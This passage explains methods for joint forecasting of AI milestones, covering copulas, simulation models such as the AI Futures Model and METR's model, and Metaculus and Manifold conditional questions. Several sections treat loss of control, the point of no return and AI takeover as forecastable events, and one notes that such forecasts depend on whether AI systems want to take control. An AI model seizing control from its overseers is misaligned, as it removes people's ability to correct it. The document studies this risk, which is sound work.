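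The solution is to forecast the occurrences first. Suppose that by 2100 a forecaster expects the following:

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid growth only | 52% |
| Loss of control only | 12% |
| Both | 8% |
| Neither | 28% |

Rapid growth has a 40% chance if people lose control and a 65% chance if they don't. The forecaster then needs a copula only for the dates in the 8% of futures where both milestones happen. In those futures each milestone again has a median date, so the concordance question works, but the forecaster has to make new marginal forecasts that assume both happen.

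If each milestone comes first in half of those futures, growth has a 56% chance of coming first and loss of control has a 16% chance. Even an extreme copula could move these figures by only four percentage points. For milestones that may well never happen, the table matters much more than the copula.

### A fixed order needs a delay

Some milestones can only come after others, either by definition or because one causes the other. A Gaussian copula doesn't enforce this order. In the worked case, B came first in 15% of futures even at r = 0.8.

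A better method is to forecast A and then add a wait that can't be negative. Suppose the wait averages five years and is exponentially distributed, so short waits are the most common and a few are very long. B then has an average date of 2040 and a standard deviation of about 7.8 years, almost the same as before. The correlation between the dates is 0.77. A Gaussian copula joining bell curves with the same averages, standard deviations and correlation would put B first 16% of the time, which can't happen when B's date is A's date plus a wait.

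SHELF has a related procedure, the extension method, which Holzhauer and colleagues recommend when experts see a natural causal link from one quantity to the other. The experts forecast B supposing that A arrives on its median date, then give a new median for B at each of several other dates for A, including very early and very late ones. This suits research automation and growth, because most forecasters think automated research would affect the economy more than the other way round. It also lets the typical wait between the two depend on when the first arrives. Growth might follow automated research by ten years if the research is automated in 2028, when there are few robots, but by three years if that happens in 2045.

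The nearest published use of these ideas for AI milestones is probably Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best engineer at an AI company but is much faster and cheaper. They started from the date when AI masters a set of research engineering tasks and listed seven gaps it would still have to cross, such as handling very large codebases and working without outside feedback. Each milestone was strictly harder than the last, so the order was fixed. They drew positively correlated lengths for the gaps, because progress that is difficult in one area is likely to be difficult in others, and then added the lengths together.

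The correlation between the gaps affects the median of the forecast as well as its width. Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate. If the gaps were always long or short together, the median total would also be 42.5 months. If they were independent, it would be longer, because each gap has a small chance of being very long, and with seven gaps at least one often is. Independence would also make a very short total much less likely, since all seven gaps would have to be short by coincidence.

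The authors replaced this model in December 2025. It also forecast a single final date, built from correlated steps. No published forecast appears to have used a copula to join dates for automated research, rapid growth and loss of control.

### Three or more milestones

Three milestones need three concordance probabilities, one for each pair, and these can contradict each other. Oakley gives an example with probabilities of 0.8 for the first and second quantities, 0.7 for the first and third, and 0.1 for the second and third. The first and second are on opposite sides of their medians 20% of the time, and the first and third 30% of the time. The second and third can therefore be on opposite sides at most 50% of the time. Their concordance probability must be at least 0.5, so the 0.1 is impossible.

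In general, the limits are

|p₁₂ + p₁₃ − 1| ≤ p₂₃ ≤ 1 − |p₁₂ − p₁₃|,

which gives 0.5 to 0.9 in this example. Answers within the limits produce a valid ("positive definite") correlation matrix, one in which no combination of the quantities would have a negative variance.

Suppose a forecaster gives a concordance probability of 0.8 for automated research and growth, and 0.8 for automated research and loss of control. The concordance probability for growth and loss of control must then be at least 0.6. Independence would make it 0.5, so a forecaster who wants to treat growth and loss of control as independent must lower at least one of the other two probabilities.

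Four milestones need six such answers and five need ten, and contradictions become more likely as the number of answers grows. Oakley advises against using the method for more than three quantities, as do Holzhauer and colleagues.

A vine builds a larger copula from copulas that each join two variables. For three milestones, the forecaster could join automated research with growth, automated research with loss of control, and then growth with loss of control *given the date of automated research*. Each pair can have its own type of copula, such as a Clayton for the first and a Gaussian for the others. If all the pairs are Gaussian, the last correlation can take any value between −1 and 1 and the combined copula is still valid. In that Gaussian case, if growth and loss of control are independent given the date of automated research, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with automated research,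 their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The number of pairs is the same as before, though, and the questions are harder because people have to imagine a fixed date for one milestone while judging how two others move together. Werner and colleagues report that experts grew more uneasy as researchers added conditions of this kind.

### How well people judge dependence

Several experiments have compared ways of asking about dependence. In one that Werner and colleagues describe, Robert Clemen and others asked MBA students about pairs such as height and weight, or a company's shares and the stock market index, and checked the answers against data. The students did best when they stated a correlation directly. A seven-point scale from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive" also worked well. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy and were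 among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations.

Other researchers, however, have found that direct estimates of correlation are unreliable, even when trained statisticians make them while looking at scatterplots. In a study of air pollution in Alabama with 14 experts, those who gave conditional probabilities were more accurate on average, although the three most accurate experts had all stated correlations directly.

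SHELF's concordance probability is what Werner and colleagues call the quadrant probability. They use "concordance probability" for a different measure, which compares two random members of a population, such as two people's heights and weights. That measure did fairly well in Clemen's experiment, but it can't be used for AI milestones because there is no population of histories to draw from. Werner and colleagues think the quadrant probability deserves more attention, mainly because it is simple and has a clear meaning for any shape of distribution. These are sensible reasons to use it, but they aren't evidence that people can estimate it accurately.

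In a study of rainfall, the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities weren't the best at judging dependence. This is especially relevant to AI panels because superforecasters earned their reputation on single questions, so their record is weaker evidence of how well they would judge the link between two milestones. Averaging may help more, since in another study the average of several people's correlation estimates became more accurate as the researchers added people.

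In their 2018 guide, Werner and colleagues list some mistakes that could affect AI forecasts. People see correlations that aren't there because they already believe in a connection. They also pay too much attention to cases where both things happen. A forecaster who keeps imagining early automated research with early growth may overlook futures where one comes early and the other late. Dividing 100 imagined futures among the four combinations of early and late dates makes those mixed cases harder to miss.

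People learn to judge correlations when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. People forecasting AI milestones get almost none, because each milestone happens once. The students' results on height and weight are therefore probably a best case.

### The SHELF asthma workshop

The best documented test of the SHELF copula method comes from the drug company Novartis. In July 2019, five of its experts met for four hours to forecast the effects of fevipiprant, an asthma drug. The final trials were nearly complete, but nobody at the meeting had seen the results.

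The company wanted the drug to reduce asthma attacks by at least 40% and to improve a measure of lung function by at least 120 ml. The experts used the extension method to forecast the reduction in attacks, starting from earlier data on the drug's effect on certain inflammatory cells. They then forecast lung function separately and used a copula to join the two forecasts.

They found the concordance probability hard to judge, so the facilitator rephrased it as a conditional question, and they tentatively settled on 0.7. They thought a plot of 10,000 simulated results for that value matched their expectations. In a plot for 0.8, the results seemed too tightly linked, and they rejected 0.5 because they were sure there was some connection. The plots helped them choose between fairly distant values, but they probably could not have told 0.7 from 0.65.

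Holzhauer and colleagues calculated a 4% chance that the drug would meet all its targets. The trials effectively ruled out both targets, and Novartis didn't apply for approval. The researchers regard this as support for expert judgement but caution against reading too much into one example.

The outcome is even weaker evidence for the copula. Two results from one drug can show whether the separate forecasts were reasonable, and the experts had thought the drug was very unlikely to meet the lung function target. But almost any concordance probability would have fitted the outcome, so the results can't show whether 0.7 was right. Testing that would take many pairs of forecasts. AI forecasters could collect some by asking about pairs of smaller events that resolve within a year or two, such as benchmark scores and company revenues.

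### When to use a copula

A copula is most useful when forecasters already have a good forecast for each milestone's date, want to know the time between milestones as well as their order, and think the milestones are linked mainly by a shared cause, such as the general pace of AI progress. Mass layoffs and a medical breakthrough might be linked this way. Forecasters then need only one more answer, about how strongly the dates are linked, to get probabilities for every combination of dates. A conditional table for three milestones requires 26 answers even if it covers only two dates.

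Conditional questions are better when the forecaster knows something specific about how one milestone would affect another, or when one could block the other. They are also better for rare outcomes, where a single number about medians barely affects the answer.

When a copula's output is much more detailed than the forecaster's beliefs, it hides what the forecaster doesn't know. Software will compute the chance that loss of control follows automated research by 14 to 17 months, even if the only input about dependence was a tentative "0.7". The simplest protection is to rerun the simulation with other plausible inputs. In the worked case, changing the concordance probability from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the chance that A comes first only from 72% to 85%, so an official could safely plan on A being more likely to come first. But if one milestone arrives very early, the chance that the other does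 too ranges from 7% to 60%, depending on the type of copula. An official whose plans depend on that number should ask forecasters about it directly.

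## Deriving a joint forecast from a simulation model

A simulation model generates milestone dates, whereas a copula joins dates that forecasters have already chosen. The modeller writes equations for how AI progresses, draws a value for each uncertain input, and uses those values to calculate when each milestone arrives. This produces one run, a complete history that puts the milestones in order, though some may never occur. Thousands of runs with different draws make a joint forecast. Nobody has to state a correlation between milestones, because all the milestones in a run depend on the same inputs.

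### A model in two lines

Suppose AI's ability rises by *g* points a year. AI can take over AI research once it has gained 6 points, and the economy takes off once it has gained 15. The waiting times from today are

T(research) = 6 / *g*

T(growth) = 15 / *g*.

The forecaster doesn't know *g* but thinks 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely.

| *g* | Automated research | Rapid growth | Wait between them |
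|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |

If AI takes over research after three years, the forecaster learns that *g* is 2 and that rapid growth will follow 4.5 years later. Someone who treated the two sets of dates as independent would assign a probability of 1/9 to rapid growth coming first, because they would include a case that occurs in no run of the model, with growth in year 5 and automated research in year 6.

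In this model, the order of the milestones depends only on which threshold is lower. Changing *g* shifts every date but not the order, so a forecaster could learn a lot about the pace of AI progress and still know nothing more about which milestone comes first.

The order of two milestones can depend on how fast AI improves if one of them has a delay that better AI doesn't shorten. Suppose rapid growth needs 12 points of ability and then two years of building factories, while the point of no return, when people lose control, needs 15 points and no building. If ability rises from zero by 1, 2 or 3 points a year, growth takes off after 14, 8 or 6 years, and the point of no return comes after 15, 7.5 or 5. Growth comes first only at the slowest rate.

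### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies this idea to AI research in much more detail. Its inputs include the growth of computing power and research staff, how much AI already speeds up the work, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Data support some of these inputs, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each run then passes through three stages:

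1. **Coding.** The modellers estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The run shows when the company gets there, allowing for the help it receives from AI along the way.
2. **Research taste.** This is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but it soon runs short of chips to run them on, so choosing the right ones matters more. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
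3. **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself without human researchers. It comes to match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and may then become superintelligent. The model's superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. If it does, progress keeps accelerating, and superintelligence can follow a superhuman researcher within months. In other runs the acceleration fades, and AI needs many more chips to reach superintelligence.

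The modellers say the step from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough. This seriously weakens a joint forecast, because job losses and economic growth depend on general ability.

### A year of revisions

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Newer data on coding ability |
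| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more ways to estimate what an Automated Coder needs |

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor. Most of that change came from a different treatment of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence about AI.

By April, AI coding ability had grown faster than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues had estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Their median dates for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier.

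The August update added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remaining wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

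which gives May 2028. In the full model, growth in uplift speeds up as AI approaches complete automation.

Each forecaster weighted the three methods and mixed the results. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three and the same model processed them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

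The forecasters disagreed far more about late dates than early ones. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029.

In November, the group used METR's estimates to select only simulation runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In those runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because the acceleration had built up more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues judged some time in 2027 likely.

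Filtering is one of the main advantages of a simulation, because a single observation updates every milestone and the links between them. But it is risky when the observation was a surprise. Even in Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance, so filtering would leave fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs, and those runs have unusual inputs. If the surprise came from a mistake in the equations instead, those runs match the evidence by accident and could be badly wrong about what follows.

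The 1.7 is uncertain. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, and that this mattered about as much as AI's help. If the two contributed equally to a doubling in the pace of progress, AI's help multiplied the pace by about 1.4. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster, but Tadepalli calculates a speed-up of only about 1.3 times from what OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep the latest AI.

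### Does early coding automation lead to a fast later stage?

In December 2025, 26% of the runs with Lifland's inputs went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model left out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The August version of the model slowed the later stages somewhat by including the time needed to train each new model. By November, the forecasters' dates for a superhuman AI researcher and for AI that beats top experts were close enough to imply a gap of only months in many futures.

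Several inputs link early coding automation to a fast later stage. In the model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, so runs that reach an Automated Coder late tend to be slower afterwards too. The forecasters' inputs follow the same pattern. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest median for an Automated Coder and the highest estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, while Lifland had the latest median and the lowest estimate.

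But an early Automated Coder could also mean a longer second stage. Coding might be automated early because it is easy compared with choosing good experiments, and AI would then have poor research taste when it became an Automated Coder. One commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues expected an Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did, but expected AI that matches top experts later than Lifland did.

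The shared inputs probably matter more, so a fast later stage should usually follow early coding automation. A user of the model can check this by sorting the runs by the date of the Automated Coder and comparing the later delay in the earliest third with that in the latest third. If the delay is shorter in the earliest third, officials would have the least warning after coding automation in the same futures where they had the least before it.

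### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model had 33. Its central equation is

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β).

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, and *S*′ is how fast it rises. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power help, and the higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find.

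People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so their labour counts for twice as much when *f* is 50% and a hundred times as much when it is 99%. Better software and more chips raise *f* along an S-shaped curve, which frees more labour to improve the software. But if α is 0.25, a hundredfold increase in effective labour speeds up software progress only about threefold.

The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. METR calls its assumptions deliberately conservative because, in the model, AI never automates the last tasks and never develops superhuman research taste, which would speed up research further.

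METR's main criticism of the AI Futures Model is about the input that sets whether each doubling of task length is easier for AI than the last. Changing that input alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR thinks task length is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the input well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives another reason for caution by comparing extrapolations of METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The AI Futures Project's August model relied less on task length, partly because forecasters disagreed so much about the doubling input.

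METR's model is easier to understand and check but much less useful for a joint forecast. It doesn't separate coding from research taste, so it can't show the delay between automating one and the other. It also assigns zero probability to full automation ever happening, purely because of the curve METR chose.

A modeller who uses a simulation still has to choose how its inputs are correlated, even without stating a correlation between milestones. METR found that a median date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research, but it draws those two inputs independently. If each had a 10% chance of being that unfavourable, both would be that unfavourable in 1% of runs. If they shared a cause, such as research involving more tacit skill than modellers realise, the chance of both could be as high as 10%.

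### Models that include the economy

Unlike the previous two models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE have economic growth as an output. Both start from an estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI, based on comparisons with the human brain. They divide the work of improving software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which speeds up further progress.

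Both models also let AI do tasks in the rest of the economy, so each run produces a path for economic output as well as for AI's abilities. In GATE, economic growth feeds back into AI progress, for example by funding more chips. From each run, a forecaster can read off when AI automates research, when growth passes 5% or 30% a year, and how long the gap between them is. The gap depends on assumptions about weak links and adoption.

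With Davidson's original inputs, his model put AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on computing power and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median inputs give 2034. An error in such an input affects every milestone in the model. If the estimate of the computing power needed for AGI is ten times too high, the model will forecast both research automation and rapid growth too late.

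### What the runs leave out

A simulation model can produce the same order of milestones in every run simply because its builder assumed that order. In the AI Futures Model, coding always comes first, then superhuman research, then superintelligence. No run could show AI spreading through ordinary jobs before it takes over research, as Erdil and Barnett expect. Counting runs would therefore give a 100% probability that research comes first, but that number reflects the model's assumption and adds no evidence to the arguments for that order.

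The dependence between milestones can also come from the model's assumptions. Tadepalli objects that the model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats all experts as one more milestone in AI research. Many people with later forecasts think this step needs data from outside AI research, which faster researchers can't easily get. METR's report has no evidence on whether such data is needed, yet filtering the runs with it made the forecasts for both milestones earlier. A modeller could represent the disagreement by adding an uncertain delay for collecting the data, perhaps zero in half of the runs and several years in the others.

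The spread of the simulation runs reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its equations. In December 2025, Lifland tried to allow for mistakes in the model by moving his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. The group's revisions over the following year were all toward earlier dates. Unknown errors are a good reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but a weaker reason to move it later.

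Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who wants dates for the actual world has to account separately for futures with a ban or a long pause.

None of the four models produces a date for loss of control. Doing so would require assumptions about whether AI systems want to take control, whether safety measures work and how governments respond. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the dates when AI gains particular abilities, when the point of no return passes and when a takeover becomes visible. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability of a little under 50%, and considers a point of no return that year unlikely but realistic.

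A forecaster can add loss of control to the simulation by estimating how likely it is given what else happens in a run. For example, each year after AI takes over research, a run might have a 5% chance of reaching the point of no return if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. The simulation draws the outcome for each year and stops or changes economic growth in the runs where people lose control. These probabilities are guesses, but the forecaster can see and change them.

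### Counting orders and mixing models

The forecaster records the date of every milestone in every run, or "never" if it doesn't arrive by the deadline. The order probability is the share of runs in which A comes before B. For a conditional forecast, the forecaster keeps only the runs in which the parent event happens and calculates the share in which the child event also happens. With 1,000 runs, the standard error on a 20% result is about 1.3 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about the model.

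Forecasters should calculate the delay between two milestones within each run, because subtracting the published medians can mislead. For example, if three runs reach milestone A in years 1, 2 and 9, and milestone B in years 4, 10 and 10, the medians are years 2 and 10, which are eight years apart. The delays within the runs are 3, 8 and 1 years, so the median delay is three years.

Forecasters can also reweight the runs while keeping the links between milestones. In August, Halstead thought his model's forecast for an Automated Coder was too confident, at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he cut the probabilities to 60% and 80%. If "nearly 90%" is taken as 90%, this means giving a weight of about 0.86 to each run that reaches the milestone before 2030, 1 to each that reaches it from 2030 to 2035, and 2 to each later run. This also changes the forecast for later stages,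 but the distribution of delays after any given Automated Coder date stays the same.

Halstead adjusted the delays separately. To allow for automated chip research, he capped the wait between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. At least half of his runs therefore complete this step within five years, regardless of the model's equations. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These corrections are reasonable, but anyone quoting the resulting delays should know that he set them partly by hand.

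Mixing models is the best way to allow for uncertainty about order. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% weight to a model in which research always comes before broad automation, 25% to one in which it does so 30% of the time, and 15% to a direct guess of 50%. The chance that research comes first is

0.60 × 100% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 50% = 75%.

The forecaster should draw whole runs from each model in these proportions rather than average the models' dates. If one model's runs reach a milestone around 2028 and another's around 2040, the average is 2034, a year in which few runs of either model may reach it. The models also have to differ in the stages that determine the order of milestones. The AI Futures Project's three methods widen the forecast for an Automated Coder, but they all lead into the same later stages, so they can't change the order.

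New evidence should change the weights on the models as well as which runs are kept. Suppose a forecaster gives one model a weight of 80% and a rival 20%, then sees an acceleration that had a 4% chance under the first model and a 20% chance under the rival. The weights become 44% and 56%. If the forecaster had only filtered the first model's runs, the forecast would rely entirely on the model that had done worse. Mixing models this way differs from mixing the views of different forecasters, who may all be using the same model.

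## Using forecasting platforms and prediction markets

A simulation's links between milestones come from one team's assumptions, so forecasters need outside evidence to compare them with, and forecasting platforms provide some. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On a prediction market, they trade contracts. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 30 cents, the implied probability is about 30%. Manifold is a prediction market where anyone can post a question and people trade in play money called mana.

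### Questions that link two events

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023 (Metaculus, 2023). Forecasters answer a "child" question twice, once supposing that a "parent" event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true. In the launch example, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's owner, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. Like any conditional table, a pair doesn't show which event would come first.

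A later Metaculus format allows the child to be a number or a date, though the parent must still be a yes-or-no event. This is probably the most useful format for a joint forecast. People could give one full range of dates for rapid growth if AI takes over AI research by 2030, and another if it doesn't.

Other questions are about what happens a set time after a milestone. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. In late October 2026, the median forecasts were that the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year and that 39.7% of American adults would have jobs, compared with about 60% now. Only 35 people had answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question. Each forecast is conditional on AGI but not on the other outcome, so the fast growth and the job losses may occur in different scenarios.

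"Which first" questions are the most direct way to ask about order. A poll on the forum LessWrong used Christiano's doubling test, which asks whether world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In December 2025, prices on Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* implied a 48% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% before AGI, and a 34% chance of two quarters of AI-driven growth above 6% before AGI. But traders had exchanged only 270 mana, worth less than 50 cents. The unemployment price also depends heavily on when traders expect AGI, because a later date leaves more time for an ordinary recession to push unemployment above 10% first.

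### The Conditional Cup and what followed

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament for conditional pairs that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, with a new pair each week and about 60 planned. Even enthusiasts could find it difficult. *Forecasting the Metaculus Conditional* was written by someone who often argued that conditional markets matter for decisions but had not brought himself to enter.

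In one of the pairs, Metaculus' *AI Wins Coding Competition in 2024?*, 18 people forecast whether there would be a frontier open-source AI. They gave it a 20% chance whether or not an AI won the coding competition. No AI won, and the open-source question resolved "yes". Metaculus cancelled the branch in which an AI won, so the result can't show whether the forecasters were right to treat the two events as unrelated.

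In August 2024, Metaculus also opened a series based on the conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues. Its main question is whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The series also includes four events that the study found most informative about that question, with a conditional pair for each. In October 2025, the page for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) showed a forecast of 2% for the main question. The forecast for extinction within five years of AGI was also 2%. Taken literally, the two figures leave almost no risk for later in the century, whereas LEAP's median expert placed half of the century's risk of AI catastrophe after 2050. But both figures are rounded to whole percentages, which could hide a large difference between them.

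Metaculus has since rebuilt its website. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus wrote that the new version cut or simplified some less-used features. He described conditional pairs as a first step towards linked trees, in which a user could set one event to true or false and see every other forecast change. By June 2026, Metaculus's guide covered yes-or-no, multiple-choice, number and date questions but not conditional pairs.

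Conditional questions were still in use at the end of 2026, though in a simpler form. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026), the condition is part of the question's wording, and forecasters answer only for the case where it is met. On 5 December, their median forecast was that US employment would fall by 2.2% between 2025 and 2035. Their median forecast if AI's benchmark scores stagnate was a rise of 0.7%.

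A reader can estimate the missing branch with the averaging rule. If stagnation has a 25% chance, the forecast without it is roughly

(−2.2% − 0.25 × 0.7%) / 0.75 ≈ −3.2%.

This is only approximate, because the rule applies to averages and these are medians. Also, 61 people gave the overall forecast and 48 gave the conditional one.

### A 57-month gap and a 26-month delay

Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive and another on when the first general AI will. The weakly general system must learn to play an old Atari game and pass a basic Turing test, a common-sense test, and a school maths exam. The general system must pass a harder Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on academic and programming questions.

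A forum post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, compared the two medians when they were April 2026 and January 2031, about 57 months apart. Yet casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, had asked for the delay from weak AGI to superintelligence directly, and the median answer was only 25.8 months. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* had seen a larger mismatch, with an 11-year gap between the dates and a delay of about 10 months. Figures from Metaculus for October 2025 show that it persisted:

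| When | Gap between the two median dates | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| The forum post | 57 months | 26 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 33 months |
| October 2026 | 38 months | 28 months |

Different definitions could explain part of it. According to the post, the delay question used the same definition of strong AI as the general AI question, despite the word "superintelligent", but it was unclear which definition of weak AGI it used. A more demanding definition of weak AGI would make the delay begin later and therefore shorten it. The end point also affects the forecast delay. In October 2025, the median was 32.6 months in the question by casens and 22.4 months in a similar question about a "superintelligent oracle".

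The date and delay questions also had different forecasters. By October 2026, about 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered the two date questions, but only 357 had answered the delay question. People who expect superintelligence to follow quickly may be more interested in forecasting the delay.

Some forecasts were probably out of date. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI on Metaculus was 23 September 2026, so more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Other forecasters may have thought that an existing system had met the conditions and that Metaculus had yet to confirm it.

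A gap like this can also arise without any mistake because, as with simulation runs, subtracting medians doesn't give the median delay. Suppose one forecaster thinks weak AGI is equally likely to arrive 12, 36 or 87 months from now. Whenever it arrives, the delay before general AI is equally likely to be 6, 26 or 140 months. The nine equally likely arrival times for general AI are:

| Weak AGI arrives after | 6-month delay | 26-month delay | 140-month delay |
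|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 | 38 | 152 |
| 36 months | 42 | 62 | 176 |
| 87 months | 93 | 113 | 227 |

Four of these are below 93 months and four are above, so 93 months is the median for general AI. That is 57 months later than the median for weak AGI, even though the median delay is only 26 months. The example's numbers were chosen to reproduce the reported mismatch, but its long delays are realistic. In November 2024, the forecast for casens's question was a 25% chance of a delay longer than 142 months and a 10.7% chance of one longer than 50 years.

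The medians alone therefore don't prove that anyone was inconsistent. The forecasts clearly allow for long delays, which probably explain much of the mismatch because they would shift it in the direction observed. Metaculus could test this by comparing the answers of people who forecast all three questions. Until then, the delay question is the better source for estimating the delay, and its range is worth quoting along with its median. In October 2026, the middle half of that forecast ran from 8 to 117 months.

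### Why unlikely conditions produce poor prices

A conditional market refunds everyone if its condition isn't met. dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* uses the example of a climate treaty. One person stakes $9 that emissions will rise if the treaty becomes law, and another stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty never becomes law, both get their money back. If many people are willing to bet at these odds, the implied chance of rising emissions given the treaty is 90%, but this doesn't mean the treaty would cause the rise.

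The refund also weakens traders' incentive to correct a bad price. Suppose a contract on rapid growth, conditional on AI research being automated by 2035, costs 50 cents. A trader who thinks it is worth 30 cents can buy the opposite contract for 50 cents, which they value at 70 cents if the condition is met. If it isn't met, the trader gets the 50 cents back after nine years, with no gain.

| Chance of automated research | Expected profit on 50 cents | Yearly return |
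|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 cents | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5 cents | 1.1% |
| 5% | 1 cent | 0.2% |

A savings account might well pay more than any of these, unless the market pays interest on stakes. So even a 20-point error could last for years, and fees further reduce the incentive to correct it.

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a popular Manifold market estimated Kamala Harris's chance of winning with each possible running mate. Traders would get back the mana they bet on anyone she didn't choose, less fees. Someone pushed the price for Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, down to 38%. Another trader spent 140 mana, worth at most 20 cents, to return it to 44%, which was Harris's overall chance at the time. He expected to lose about 3 mana in fees. Manifold's politics newsletter then cited the price in four paragraphs on why Harris should consider Whitmer.

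The newsletter's author agreed with the criticism and said that citing the price had been sloppy. He thought conditional markets could still be useful when the parent had more than a 25% chance and the two events had no strong common cause. That is a sensible minimum for a market that settles within months. Judging by the returns in the table, even a likely parent may not be enough for AI milestones a decade away.

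Conditional probabilities from real-money markets can also be unreliable. In 2016, traders on the betting exchange Betfair could estimate a presidential candidate's chance of winning if nominated by dividing the price for winning by the price for the nomination. For candidates with less than about a 10% chance of nomination, the results ranged from 0% to 100%. When both prices are low, a small error in either can change the result greatly. If a contract on the conditioning event costs 4 cents and a contract on both events costs 2 cents, the conditional probability is 50%, but a one-cent error in the second price would make it 25% or 75%.

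### Markets that price every combination

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed a way for people to trade on links between events without finding someone to bet against. An automated market maker accepts every trade, using what Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, call a market scoring rule. In the usual version, a trader who moves a probability from *p* to *q* receives

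*b* × ln(*q* / *p*) if the event happens, and

*b* × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)) if it doesn't,

where *b* sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is 100, moving a forecast from 30% to 50% earns 51 points if the event happens and loses 34 if it doesn't. The sponsor covers the market maker's losses, which have a fixed limit.

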